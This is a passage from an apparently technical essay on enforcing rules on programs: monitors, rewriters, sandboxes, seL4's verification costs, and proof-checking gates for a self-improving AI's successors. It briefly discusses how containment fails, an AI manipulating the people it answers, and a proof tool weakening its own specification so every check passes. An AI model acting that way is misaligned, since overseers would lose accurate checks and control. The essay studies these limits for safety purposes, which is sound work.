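Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state forever. Write $\sigma_{..i}$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. A set of runs $S$ is a safety property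 if

$$\sigma \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_{..i}\,\beta \notin S.$$

This means that every run outside $S$ reaches a point after which no continuation $\beta$ can save it. A set of runs $L$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in L,$$

which means that every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies $L$. "Never calls delete" is a safety property. "Eventually finishes" and "every request eventually gets an answer" are liveness properties.

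A monitor can't enforce a liveness property, because there is never a point at which stepping in is justified. If a program has run for a billion steps without answering, the answer may still come at the next step, and stopping the program would ensure that it never does. In an example of Schneider's, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the seller may still do nothing.

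Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of individual runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "always returns a legal move" combines "never returns an illegal move" with "eventually returns a move". A deadline replaces the liveness part with a safety property, because a program misses a deadline at a definite moment. This is why `timed` could guarantee a move and `wrapped` could not.

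A deadline helps only if the enforcer has a way to meet it. `timed` can always meet its deadline because it has a legal move of its own to play. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, though this does little to help whoever is waiting.

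### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to enforce a rule on a program. A static checker accepts or rejects the program before it runs. A monitor watches the program as it runs and intervenes if it is about to break the rule. A rewriter changes the program's text before it runs, as the editor did with `search`.

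A static checker that must finish and give the right answer for every program can enforce exactly the decidable properties. A runtime monitor can also enforce some undecidable properties, but only those whose violations a machine can confirm in finite time. "Never calls delete" is one of these, since a machine can list the programs that do call delete.

A rewriter must meet two conditions, both of which we proved for `wrapped`. The rewritten program must always obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the two programs must be equivalent. The designer chooses what "equivalent" means and may, for instance, ignore differences in speed. The four rules below show how the methods differ.

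| Rule | Static checker | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever write there would solve the halting problem, but a monitor that blocks such writes only has to check the program's next step.

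The rule about the secret file applies to programs that can list the contents of a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret. Each program has to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor can't enforce this, because whether a run breaks the rule depends on what the program would have done in a different run. The monitor could run the program twice, once with the file and once without, but the two runs might reach the same result at different speeds. The monitor could then be left waiting for one run to catch up, with no way to determine whether it ever will.

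A rewriter can stop the program from reacting to the file, without determining whether it would have, by giving it a directory listing that leaves the file out. If the program would have ignored the file anyway, its behavior doesn't change.

The last rule asks for very little, but no rewriter can enforce it if "equivalent" means halting on the same inputs. Hamlen and colleagues prove this by showing that such a rewriter could decide whether an arbitrary program `p` ever halts on any input:

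1. Write a program `q` that takes a number `i` and an input `x` and runs `p` on `x` for `i` steps. If `p` has halted by then, `q` halts. Otherwise `q` loops forever.
2. Rewrite `q`. The new program must halt on at least one pair `i` and `x`, and we can find such a pair by trying all pairs for longer and longer.
3. Run `p` on that `x` for `i` steps. If `p` halts, the answer is yes.
4. If it doesn't, then `q` loops on a pair on which its rewritten version halts. The rewriter may make such a change only if `q` broke the rule, which means that `q` never halts. In that case `p` never halts on any input, and the answer is no.

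Rice's theorem says that no procedure can answer this question for every `p`, so the rewriter cannot exist.

### A predictable host for unpredictable code

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program whatsoever. CSER replied that a designer could leave this ability out. But the designer can also keep the ability and confine the programs:

```
define host(text, input):
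    set up a private memory holding only text and input
    while text has a next instruction:
        if it only computes with the private memory:
            carry it out
        else:
            return "refused"
    return the answer stored in the private memory
```

Given the right text and enough memory, `host` can compute anything that a computer can compute, so no procedure can tell in every case what it will answer, or whether it will answer at all. But we can prove that it never calls delete. The invariant is that nothing outside the private memory has changed. This is true at the start, and it stays true after each pass through the loop because `host` rejects any instruction that would change anything outside that memory. The proof depends only on these few lines, so it holds for any program that `text` contains.

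The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on the same kind of isolation. It uses a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then executes `HarmHumans()`. They note that running the machine harms nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. All the harm comes from `HarmHumans()`, so being able to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable.

The guarantee for `host` does not cover what people do with its answers. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's experiment as evidence that even an AI that only answers questions might manipulate the people it talks to. They also mention Yampolskiy's proposal to limit such a system to yes-or-no answers. This would restrict what the system can communicate, but someone could still act on a harmful "yes".

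A designer can confine a program without interpreting each instruction the way `host` does. In sandboxing, as Schneider describes it, a tool inserts checks into a program before it runs so that the program never reaches memory outside its own area. Úlfar Erlingsson and Schneider built prototypes for Intel processors and for Java that insert a whole monitor this way. The program must not be able to change the monitor's variables or jump past its checks, just as a self-rewriting program must not be able to remove its gate. An operating system can also isolate programs from the outside, as seL4 provably does.

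Analyzers can reduce the number of checks a program has to run, because a tool can leave out any check that an analyzer proves will always pass. In the earlier table example, the interval analyzer proved that the loop writes only to slots 0 to 9, so the loop needs no check. It could not prove that the write to `table[x + y]` stays within the table, so a tool would insert a test before that write. Since `x + y` is always 9, the test never fails and the program works as before. When an analyzer returns "unknown", the tool can therefore add a check, which slows the program slightly, instead of rejecting the program.

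### Limits of enforcement

A filter needs a check that always finishes. If `P` returns programs instead of chess moves, and every program it returns must finish on all inputs, the check is undecidable. The filter could use a sound analyzer instead, but it would reject some programs that do finish on all inputs. A self-improving system has this problem because its outputs are its successors. Instead of judging each successor, the designer can run it inside a step counter, as `timed` does with `P`. If the outer program also does this to whatever the successor produces, every later version has the same limit.

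Monitoring avoids undecidability only if it is also safe to wait and see what the program does. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it is done, the service lends the resource to another. A program may send this signal only if it will never use the resource again. A monitor can easily detect a later use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the signal is sent, whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

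A monitor's intervention must also obey the rules. If a monitor can only stop programs, it can't enforce a rule that a program must save its work before it stops. The chess filter can always substitute a legal move, but a program that steers an aircraft may have no safe default.

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rule it was given. The rule "no sending after reading a file" protects the file only if "send" covers every way of getting a message out. Schneider warns that there may be many, some obvious and others hidden deep in the system, and that the designer has to find them all.

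Finally, a filter cannot make a bad program good. If `P` returns only nonsense, `wrapped` plays the first move on the list every time. The designer could demand good moves instead of legal ones, but the filter would then need a way to recognize a good move and a good move to use as its default. A designer who could supply both would have little need for `P`. But recognizing a good answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. If `P` looks for the prime factors of a large number, a filter can check that its answers are prime and that their product is the original number. If either check fails, the filter can return "no answer", so it never returns a wrong result. The filter could also find the factors itself by trying every smaller number, but this takes far too long for large numbers, so `P` is still useful.

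## What does it cost to build software so that it can be proved correct?

A monitor can enforce its rule only if the operating system beneath it works. If a bug in the system lets a program overwrite the monitor's memory, the monitor can no longer restrain that program. The most critical part of an operating system is the kernel, which has full control of the hardware, so a single error there can do any amount of damage. seL4, the kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, is an unusually well-documented example of software designed to be proved correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, who built seL4, report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) how long each part of the proof took and what they gave up in features and speed.

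### What the proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Everything else, including the software that drives disks and screens, runs outside it. This keeps the kernel down to about 10,000 lines of code.

The specification describes what each operation does but not how. For example, the scheduler decides which program runs next. Slightly simplified, its specification and the more detailed design look like this:

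```
specification:
    switch to any program that is ready, or idle

design:
    for each priority, from highest to lowest:
        for each program in queue[priority]:
            if the program is ready:
                switch to it and stop looking
            remove it from the queue
    idle
```

The design may do only what the specification permits. To prove this, Klein and colleagues define a relation $R$ between states of the specification and states of the design. They then show that the design never takes a step that the specification cannot match. Write $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for states of the specification, and $s$ and $s'$ for states of the design before and after a step:

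$$R(\sigma, s) \text{ and } s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma':\ \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

If the two start in related states, induction extends the match to runs of any length. The team did this twice, once between the specification and the design and once between the design and the C code.

They wrote the proofs by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. People can use Isabelle/HOL to prove any property they can state, whereas an analyzer like the interval analyzer handles only certain kinds. But they have to find the invariants themselves, which the analyzer does automatically.

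### Thirty-one person-years

Klein and colleagues give the effort in person-years, some of them rough estimates:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building tools and libraries for the proofs | 9 |
| Writing the specification and setting up the design model | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the design | 3 |
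| Proving an optimized path for messages | 0.4 |
| Proving security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |
| Describing and proving system configurations | 2 |

The total effort was about 31 person-years. The proof that the C code meets the specification, including the tools, took more than nine times as long as the kernel itself.

A second kernel would be cheaper because the tools now exist. Klein and colleagues expect it to take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof. By a standard formula, an ordinary kernel of this size would take 4 person-years, so on their estimate a proof doubles the work. They put the first kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code and a repeat at $127. The industry's rule of thumb for a high-level security certificate, which requires less than a full proof, is $1,000 per line. The figures for a repeat are forecasts by the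 people who developed the method, so they deserve some caution.

The proof is much longer than the program. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the first version of the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

Invariants took up 80 percent of the effort of proving that the design meets the specification. Suppose the kernel keeps its programs in a linked list, in which each entry stores the location of its neighbors. An invariant might be that if one entry points forward to another, the second points back to the first. Any function that writes to memory could overwrite part of the list by accident, so the team had to prove each such invariant for the whole kernel, not just for the functions that add and remove entries.

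### What the designers gave up

This gave the designers a strong reason to keep shared data to a minimum. seL4's top-level shared data consists of five arrays, two integers and four pointers. The designers made several other choices for the sake of the proof:

- Most calls to the kernel first check all arguments and permissions without changing anything, and only then act. Once the kernel starts to act, it cannot fail, so nobody has to write or verify code that undoes a half-finished operation.
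- Programs outside the kernel decide who gets how much memory. The team had to prove that the kernel hands out memory correctly, but not that anyone's decisions about memory are sensible.
- The C code contains no goto statements, no calls to functions whose address the program looks up as it runs, and no pointers to a function's local variables.

The restrictions, such as the ban on goto, seem to have done little harm. Klein and colleagues say that designing for the proof repeatedly led them to a better design. They first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a language that makes it hard to change shared data without noticing, and then rewrote it in C. Including the Haskell version, seL4 took 2.2 person-years to develop, compared with about 6 for Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family.

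Other choices took away features users want. When several processors run the kernel at once, each can change data that another is using, which makes proofs much harder. Klein and colleagues therefore verified seL4 for a single processor. The seL4 project still lists multicore versions among its unverified configurations.

The designers also limited interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. If an interrupt could stop the kernel anywhere, the team would have to prove at every point that whatever ran in between left the kernel's data intact. seL4 runs with interrupts mostly switched off and looks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the current operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation, including all its checks.

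As a result, a device's interrupt might have to wait as long as 481 microseconds, according to Klein and colleagues' analysis, although the longest delay they observed was 95. They estimate that they could reduce the guaranteed limit to about 60 if they dropped the requirement for a proof, close to the 41 they calculated for QNX, a commercial system designed for fast responses. They would have to allow interrupts during many of the kernel's more complex operations, and each new point where an interrupt could occur would add invariants that are hard to prove. They accept the delay, which they consider tolerable for many real-time systems but not for all.

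### How fast is the verified kernel?

Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, because so much of the operating system runs outside the kernel. The usual measure of speed is therefore the number of processor cycles that the kernel needs to deliver one short message. Klein and colleagues report these figures for the same type of processor board:

| Kernel | Cycles per message |
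|---|---|
| OKL4 2.1, unverified | 206 |
| seL4 before the proof of the message path | 224 |
| seL4 after the proof exposed errors | 259 |
| seL4 after further verified optimization | 227 |
| Fastest unverified version of seL4 | 188 |

The verified kernel was about 10 percent slower than OKL4 and 21 percent slower than the fastest unverified seL4. The jump from 224 to 259 came from adding necessary checks that the proof exposed as missing from the faster version, so it is not really due to verification itself.

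Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the optimizations behind the 188-cycle version. But the optimizations depend on the processor and keep changing, and many save too little time to be worth a new proof. Verification slowed kernels far more in the late 1970s, when a group at UCLA had to simplify the kernel it was trying to verify so much that it ran ten times slower.

In 2014, a proof about the machine code also required a slower kernel. The team compiled the kernel with GCC, and the more GCC optimizes, the harder it is to match the machine code to the C code. The proof worked at a lower optimization setting than the kernel normally uses, which typically slowed calls to the kernel by 15 to 25 percent. Even then, the proof did not cover the optimized message path. At the usual setting, it succeeded for 79 percent of the functions.

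seL4's *Performance* now claims that the kernel is 2 to 10 times as fast as any other microkernel on key benchmarks. The project's original goal was to lose no more than 10 percent in performance. The project publishes its measurements and what others need to repeat them, but acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce.

Making seL4 provable slows it so little partly because hardware operations take most of the time. Mi, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SkyBridge*, broke down the 493 cycles that seL4 needed to deliver a message on an Intel processor. The kernel's own checks and bookkeeping took only 98. The rest went to entering and leaving the kernel and to switching from one program's memory to another's. Removing all of the kernel's checks and bookkeeping would therefore cut delivery time by only 20 percent.

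SkyBridge saves much more by letting programs call each other without entering the kernel. It improved the performance of three microkernels by 82 percent or more on average. But it puts 1,500 lines of new code beneath the kernel, and the kernel can no longer check each message. seL4's proof covers neither the new code nor the messages that bypass the kernel.

### Using the old code as the specification

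A proof can also make it easier to optimize a program, because programmers can take a risk and then find out for certain whether it was safe. seL4's optimized message path is a good example. When a server has finished a request, it makes a single call to the kernel that sends the reply and waits for the next request. The general code and the optimized code do this in different orders:

```
general code:
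    send the reply
    look up where the next request will arrive
    wait there

optimized code:
    look up where the next request will arrive
    if this is not the common case:
        run the general code instead
    send the reply and wait
```

The optimized code does all its checks at the start, which lets it skip a lot of work in the common case. But it looks up the server's waiting place before sending the reply, while the general code looks it up afterwards. If sending a reply could change the result of the lookup, the optimized code would sometimes make the server wait in the wrong place.

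Klein and colleagues identified the part of the kernel's data that the lookup depends on. They then proved that sending a reply never changes that part, so the lookup gives the same result in either order. They handled other reorderings similarly and proved that the optimized code always does what the general code would have done. The optimized functions have 287 lines of C, and their proof has 5,913 lines. One experienced engineer did the work in about five person-months and found a few errors in rare cases, which are easy to miss in testing.

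Nobody had to write a new description of what the kernel should do, because the general code served as the specification. The same approach would work for a self-improving system whose successor does the same things faster. The system could prove that the two programs are equivalent even if nobody had ever stated what the first one was for. But any faults in the old program would become part of the specification.

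Invariants can also simplify an optimization. In one case, the team used invariants they had already proved to reduce a change of about 20 lines to one. They also wrote a tool that takes a short description of how to pack several small values into one word of memory and generates the C code with its specification and proof. On ARM processors, this code is smaller and faster than the code GCC produces with its own packing method. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* proposes generating code and proof together for whole applications, so that people would not have to write each proof by hand.

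### The price of a change

A self-improving system has to pay for a proof at every step, so the cost of updating a proof matters more than the cost of the first one. The seL4 team updated its proofs for years as the kernel changed:

| Change | Extra proof work |
|---|---|
| Small local optimization | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines a few existing ones | Less than a quarter of a month |
| Scheduler queues that contain only ready programs | 9 months |
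| Single-use permission to reply to a message | About 1 year |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | 1.5–2 years |

These are months and years of one person's work. The small optimizations took about a day to write, as did the new call.

The number of lines changed doesn't reliably predict the proof effort. The single-use permissions amounted to less than 5 percent of the code, but they took 17 percent of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it also did so while sending messages, when some of those conditions no longer held. The team had to change several invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

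The change to the scheduler shows the same thing. In the design above, the queues may contain programs that are not ready, and the scheduler removes them as it searches. If many of them pile up, one search can take a long time. The new version keeps them out of the queues. The idea is simple, but it adds an invariant that every function in the kernel has to preserve.

If a gate requires proofs, a successor with a large, separate new feature would therefore take much less work to approve than one with a small change to a central idea. However, the team never had to update the proof for bug fixes, a very common kind of change, because the verified code needed none.

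### Errors at the edges

To prove the theorem about seL4, Klein and colleagues assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, that the few hundred lines of handwritten machine instructions are correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. Their proof leaves out the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel.

At first the team also had to trust the compiler. To avoid this, they tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness, but the verified kernel crashed. The fault was in the instructions for the linker, the program that joins pieces of compiled code. The team had written these instructions for GCC and relied on behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. Neither the kernel's proof nor the compiler's covered the linker. The team later compared the finished machine code directly with the C code, which covers mistakes by both the compiler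 and the linker.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification since the proof was finished in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. People have found defects in the unverified configurations, and small ones in every kind of code or hardware that the proof assumes to be correct, including the startup code. This is the project's account of its own product, but the pattern is plausible because errors did turn up in the parts the proof did not cover.

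CompCert provides independent evidence of the same pattern. Researchers tested it and ten other C compilers by generating random programs and comparing the results, and they found bugs in every compiler. One of the programs that CompCert got wrong was this:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. Both are greater than -1, so the function should always return 1, but the code CompCert produced returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the part of the compiler that reads and prepares the source text, which the proof did not cover at the time. The testers also found that CompCert's model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so the compiler could satisfy its specification and still produce an instruction that broke that limit.

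In CompCert, the testers found none of the optimization errors that they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer get its development version to produce wrong code. Random testing cannot prove that no errors remain, but the same method had found hundreds in other compilers.

### Is the specification right?

Writing seL4's specification took four person-months, but getting it right took much longer. While proving that the design met the specification, the team made about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these fixed errors, and the rest made the proof easier.

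When a proof fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong. For example, one line of the kernel mistakenly checked for 0, when ARM's interrupt controller returns 255 to indicate that no interrupt is waiting. In other cases, the code limited the size of some value and the specification didn't mention the limit, so the team added it to the specification. A proof checker can detect the mismatch in both cases, but somebody who knows what the kernel is for has to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

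A specification can also be too permissive. The scheduler specification above always allows the scheduler to idle, so a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy that part of the specification, just as an engine that plays the first legal move on its list satisfies the rules of chess.

Permissive specifications cause a subtler problem when the property to be proved is secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a program to return any digit from 0 to 9. A program that returns the last digit of somebody's password meets the specification but leaks a secret. Similarly, seL4's scheduler could have revealed information through its choice of which program to run. Before they could prove secrecy for seL4, Klein and colleagues had to rewrite the specification to leave no such choices open and update the existing proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much work as the proof of secrecy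 itself.

That proof revealed information leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most were not coding errors, and users can prevent them by configuring the kernel properly. The proof does not cover leaks through the processor's cache, where one program may learn about another by timing its own memory accesses.

The seL4 project therefore continues to test verified code, to find places where the specification differs from what the developers wanted rather than places where the code differs from the specification.

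### If the proofs were free

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to take over the work of finding proofs. The figures for seL4, whose proofs people wrote by hand, suggest how much labor this could save. The kernel and the proof of its C code took 22.7 person-years, including 11 for the proofs and 9 for tools to support them. If the proofs and tools required no human work, writing the kernel, its specification and its design model would still take 2.7 person-years. That is less than the 4 person-years that the standard formula gives for an ordinary kernel with no proof.

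This is a best case, because some of those 11 years must have gone into deciding what to do about hundreds of mismatches between the specification and the design. A tool that finds proofs could report the mismatches sooner, but people would still have to make the decisions. If the tool were allowed to edit the specification, it could make any proof succeed by weakening what it has to prove.

The effort needed to prove a much larger program correct is harder to estimate. Linux has tens of millions of lines, thousands of times as many as seL4. If the number of functions and the number of invariants both doubled, and every function had to preserve every invariant, there would be four times as many combinations to check. The seL4 team did not see this kind of growth when they added interrupts and address spaces. They increased the design by 37 percent and changed another 12 percent of it, which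 took about 32 percent as much effort as they had put into the proof until then. But this is only one example, from a kernel whose designers worked hard to keep its parts separate.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

Kernels and compilers are good candidates for proof because people can define exactly what they should do. A kernel's designers decide what each call should do. A compiler must produce machine code that does what the source program does, which is simple to state once somebody has defined the programming language and the processor. Even so, the specification of the seL4 kernel needed hundreds of corrections.

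No such definition exists for a program that recommends medical treatments. People could write down some requirements, such as never recommending two drugs that a given table lists as dangerous together, and prove that the program meets them. That proof might cost about as much as seL4's. But they could not prove that the program recommends the best treatment, because nobody can state precisely what "best" means for every patient. Cheaper proofs or more experienced proof engineers would not change this.

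A verified kernel can still limit the damage that such a program does. seL4's integrity proof shows that one program cannot change another's data without permission, provided the system is set up correctly. The proof does not depend on what either program is for, so it also covers the treatment program. That program could still harm a patient by giving bad advice, but it could not alter the patient's records without permission.

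## Which improvements does a demand for proof exclude?

Some programs meet their specification, but no proof exists that they do. A gate that requires proofs would reject these programs even if proofs took no effort to produce and every specification captured exactly what people want. How much a self-improving system loses this way depends on what it has to prove.

If the gate rejects a program but accepts another that gives the same output for every input, the system can use the second one and loses at most some speed. If the gate rejects every program that computes a certain function, the system loses that function, and rewriting the program won't help. Below, the gate checks proofs in a proof system $T$ that proves only true statements and includes the usual axioms of arithmetic.

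### Claims that a finished run can prove

If a program returns 1 on input 0, the record of its run proves that it does. The proof may be as long as the run itself, but it always exists, so a demand for proof excludes none of the programs with this property. The same is true of any finite list of inputs, such as a thousand exam questions whose answers the designer already knows.

### Claims that something never happens

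If the gate requires proof that a program never calls delete, it must reject some harmless programs, and infinitely many of them, as Poonen noted for proof systems in general. This is because the programs it would accept are computably enumerable, since a machine can try every pair of a program and a possible certificate, but the set of all programs that never call delete is not computably enumerable.

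But the system can still do what these programs do. If an editor replaces every call to delete with `stop`, as it did with `search`, the edited program is provably harmless, and it behaves the same as the original if the original was harmless.

$T$ can't prove that the two programs behave identically, because that would also prove the original harmless. If the gate also requires a proof that the program answers every question, the edited version can fail. The original might provably answer every question, while $T$ cannot rule out that the edited version reaches a `stop` without answering.

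### Claims that a program always finishes

For "finishes on every input", the system can lose a function. A machine can list all programs that have a valid proof in $T$ that they always finish. Number them in the order in which they appear, treat their outputs as numbers, and write:

```
define escape(n):
    q = the n-th program on the list
    return 1 + (output of q on input n)
```

`escape` finishes on every input, because the list never runs out and every program on it does finish. But on input `n` its output differs from the `n`-th program's, so no program on the list computes the same function as `escape`. $T$ therefore cannot prove that `escape` always finishes, even if a programmer rewrites it without changing the function it computes. The same construction gave `beyond`, which ruled out a tool for making every program finish.

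The system can lose a function only if no program computes it within a step limit that $T$ can prove is always possible to compute. Suppose that `p` computes some function and never takes more than $t(n)$ steps on input $n$, where $t$ is such a limit. Then we can stop `p` after $t(n)$ steps and return 0 if it has not answered. $T$ can prove that the new program always finishes, and it computes the same function as `p` because `p` always answers within the limit. This works even if $T$ can prove nothing about `p` itself.

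The limit can be enormous. It could be $2^n$, or $2^{2^n}$, or a tower of $n$ twos. So the system loses a function only if every program that computes it exceeds every such limit, and does so on infinitely many inputs. (If there were only finitely many exceptions, we could add a large enough constant to the limit.)

Goodstein sequences are an example that nobody built by diagonalization. Each starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The sequence that starts at 4 continues with 26, 41, 60 and 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence eventually reaches 0 from any starting number. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the usual axioms of arithmetic are not enough to show this. If $T$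 has only those axioms, it cannot prove that a program for counting the steps always finishes, however the program is written. The number of steps from 4 has more than 120 million digits, so a system that has to do without this function loses nothing it could ever have used.

### Proving that a successor is better

Moser and colleagues remark that a gate which accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. Their score is 1 if a program returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a successor scores higher than the current program, one has to show that the successor returns 1 and that the current program never does. A finished run proves the claim about the successor. If the current program stops with some other answer, a finished run settles its score as well. The difficult case is a current program that runs forever when $T$ cannot prove that it does. The gate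 then rejects a real improvement because of something it can't establish about the old program. For example:

```
define current(input):
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    return 1
```

Somebody proposes to replace this with the single line `return 1`. Running the new program shows that it has a perfect score. But it scores higher than the old one only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the gate must reject it until somebody proves the conjecture.

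This seems a poor reason to reject a perfect program, and a slightly weaker demand avoids the problem. If the gate requires only a proof that the successor scores at least as high, any successor that returns 1 passes. The gate then accepts every improvement by this score, along with some changes that make no difference.

With more than one task, the weaker demand is not always enough. Suppose the score is the number of inputs, out of ten, on which a program returns 1. A successor that succeeds on six inputs is no worse than the current program if the current program succeeds on at most six, and that may again be impossible to prove. But the system can submit a combination of the two:

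```
define both(input):
    run current and proposed on input, one step each in turn
    return 1 as soon as either of them returns 1
```

`both` succeeds wherever the current program does, and $T$ can prove this from the text of `both` without proving anything about the two programs inside it. `both` also succeeds wherever the proposed program does, so if the proposed program is an improvement, `both` is too. However, `both` takes about twice as long to run, and the method works only if the system can check whether an answer is right. Passing the gate also doesn't show whether the change was worth making.

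A designer could instead limit how long each program runs, so that running it always determines its score. Moser and colleagues prove that if the number of proposals and the time for producing each one are also limited, a search can be sound and still find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever there is one.

They also show how such a score can mislead. In one instance of their construction, the first program solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each, so its time-limited score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the time limit but leaves it unable to solve another. The gate approves all five updates, which raise the time-limited score from 0 to 5 but reduce the number of tasks the program can solve at all from 10 to 5. No program in this example consults the gate or is designed to deceive it. If the system had kept the old program running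 alongside each new one, as `both` does, it would not have lost those five tasks.

### How fast can a provable program be?

When a slow program has already been proven correct, a demand for proof can exclude only improvements in speed. For example, one program might decide whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes by trying all the pairs, while another returns "yes" at once. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the two programs compute the same function, but a gate that requires proof can't accept the faster one until the conjecture is proved.

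Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, shows how well a system can do if it uses only programs that it can prove correct. His algorithm starts from any program $p^*$ for the task, however slow, and divides its time among three jobs:

- It spends 10 percent going through all possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ and never takes longer than a time limit $t_p$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
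- It spends 10 percent working out the time limits on the list for the input at hand, and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
- It spends 80 percent running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, until one of these runs ends with an answer.

Call this algorithm $M$. For every program $p$ that has such a proof, and every input $x$,

$$\text{time}_M(x) \le 5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

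Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the limit $t_p(x)$, which is usually short. The numbers $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on the input. On large enough inputs, $M$ therefore takes at most about five times the limit for the best provable program, even if nobody has discovered that program. For example, the textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $2n^3$ steps, and Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes some multiple of $n^{2.81}$. If some provable method needs only a multiple of $n^2 \log n$ steps, $M$ already comes within a factor of five of it for large tables.

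The catch is in the other two terms. Writing $l$ for length in bits, Hutter gives

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O\big(l(\text{proof})^2\big).$$

A proof of 1,000 bits would fill about two lines of text, but $M$ may need more than $10^{300}$ steps to be sure of reaching it. The search through proofs doesn't depend on the input, so $M$ could save its progress and do the search only once, but even one search would take too many steps. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that the factor of 5 can be brought as close to 1 as one likes, but points out that constants beyond $2^{500}$ are meaningless in our universe. Hutter hopes that a cleverer search for proofs could make the constants smaller.

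The demand for proof sometimes excludes large gains in speed, even on large inputs. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is vastly faster on all but finitely many inputs. $M$ can compute these functions, so for each of them some program is vastly faster than $M$. But $M$ is at most a constant factor and a constant delay slower than any program that $T$ can prove correct, so $T$ cannot prove the faster program correct. Blum constructed his functions to have this property, so they are weak evidence about the tasks that people want done.

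The gate would reject $M$ itself. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with noticing that $T$ cannot prove that $M$ computes the same function as $p^*$. $M$ gives right answers only because $T$ never proves a false statement about which programs are equivalent, and by Gödel's theorem $T$ cannot prove this about itself.

### Infallibility and intelligence

Some writers see a deeper trade-off behind these losses, in which a system must give up guarantees to be intelligent. Turing made the best-known remark of this kind in a February 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004). He was answering an objection to intelligent machines. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort all formulas into provable and unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually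 reach a decision.

Turing replied that mathematicians also make blunders when they try new methods, and that people should allow the machine to do the same. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He thought that several theorems came close to establishing this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that doesn't claim to be infallible.

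The theorems concern a machine that must answer every question and never be wrong. A gate can easily avoid errors if it is allowed to withhold approval. It would do mathematics poorly by itself because it never guesses, but another part of the system can do the guessing. That part can be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, as long as the gate approves only what it can check. Mathematicians work in much the same way when they guess freely in private and publish only what they can prove. Turing's remark therefore gives no reason to think that the part proposing successors must be unintelligent. The remark does apply to the whole system in one respect, because the gate will never approve a good guess that has no proof.

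### Predictability and computational power

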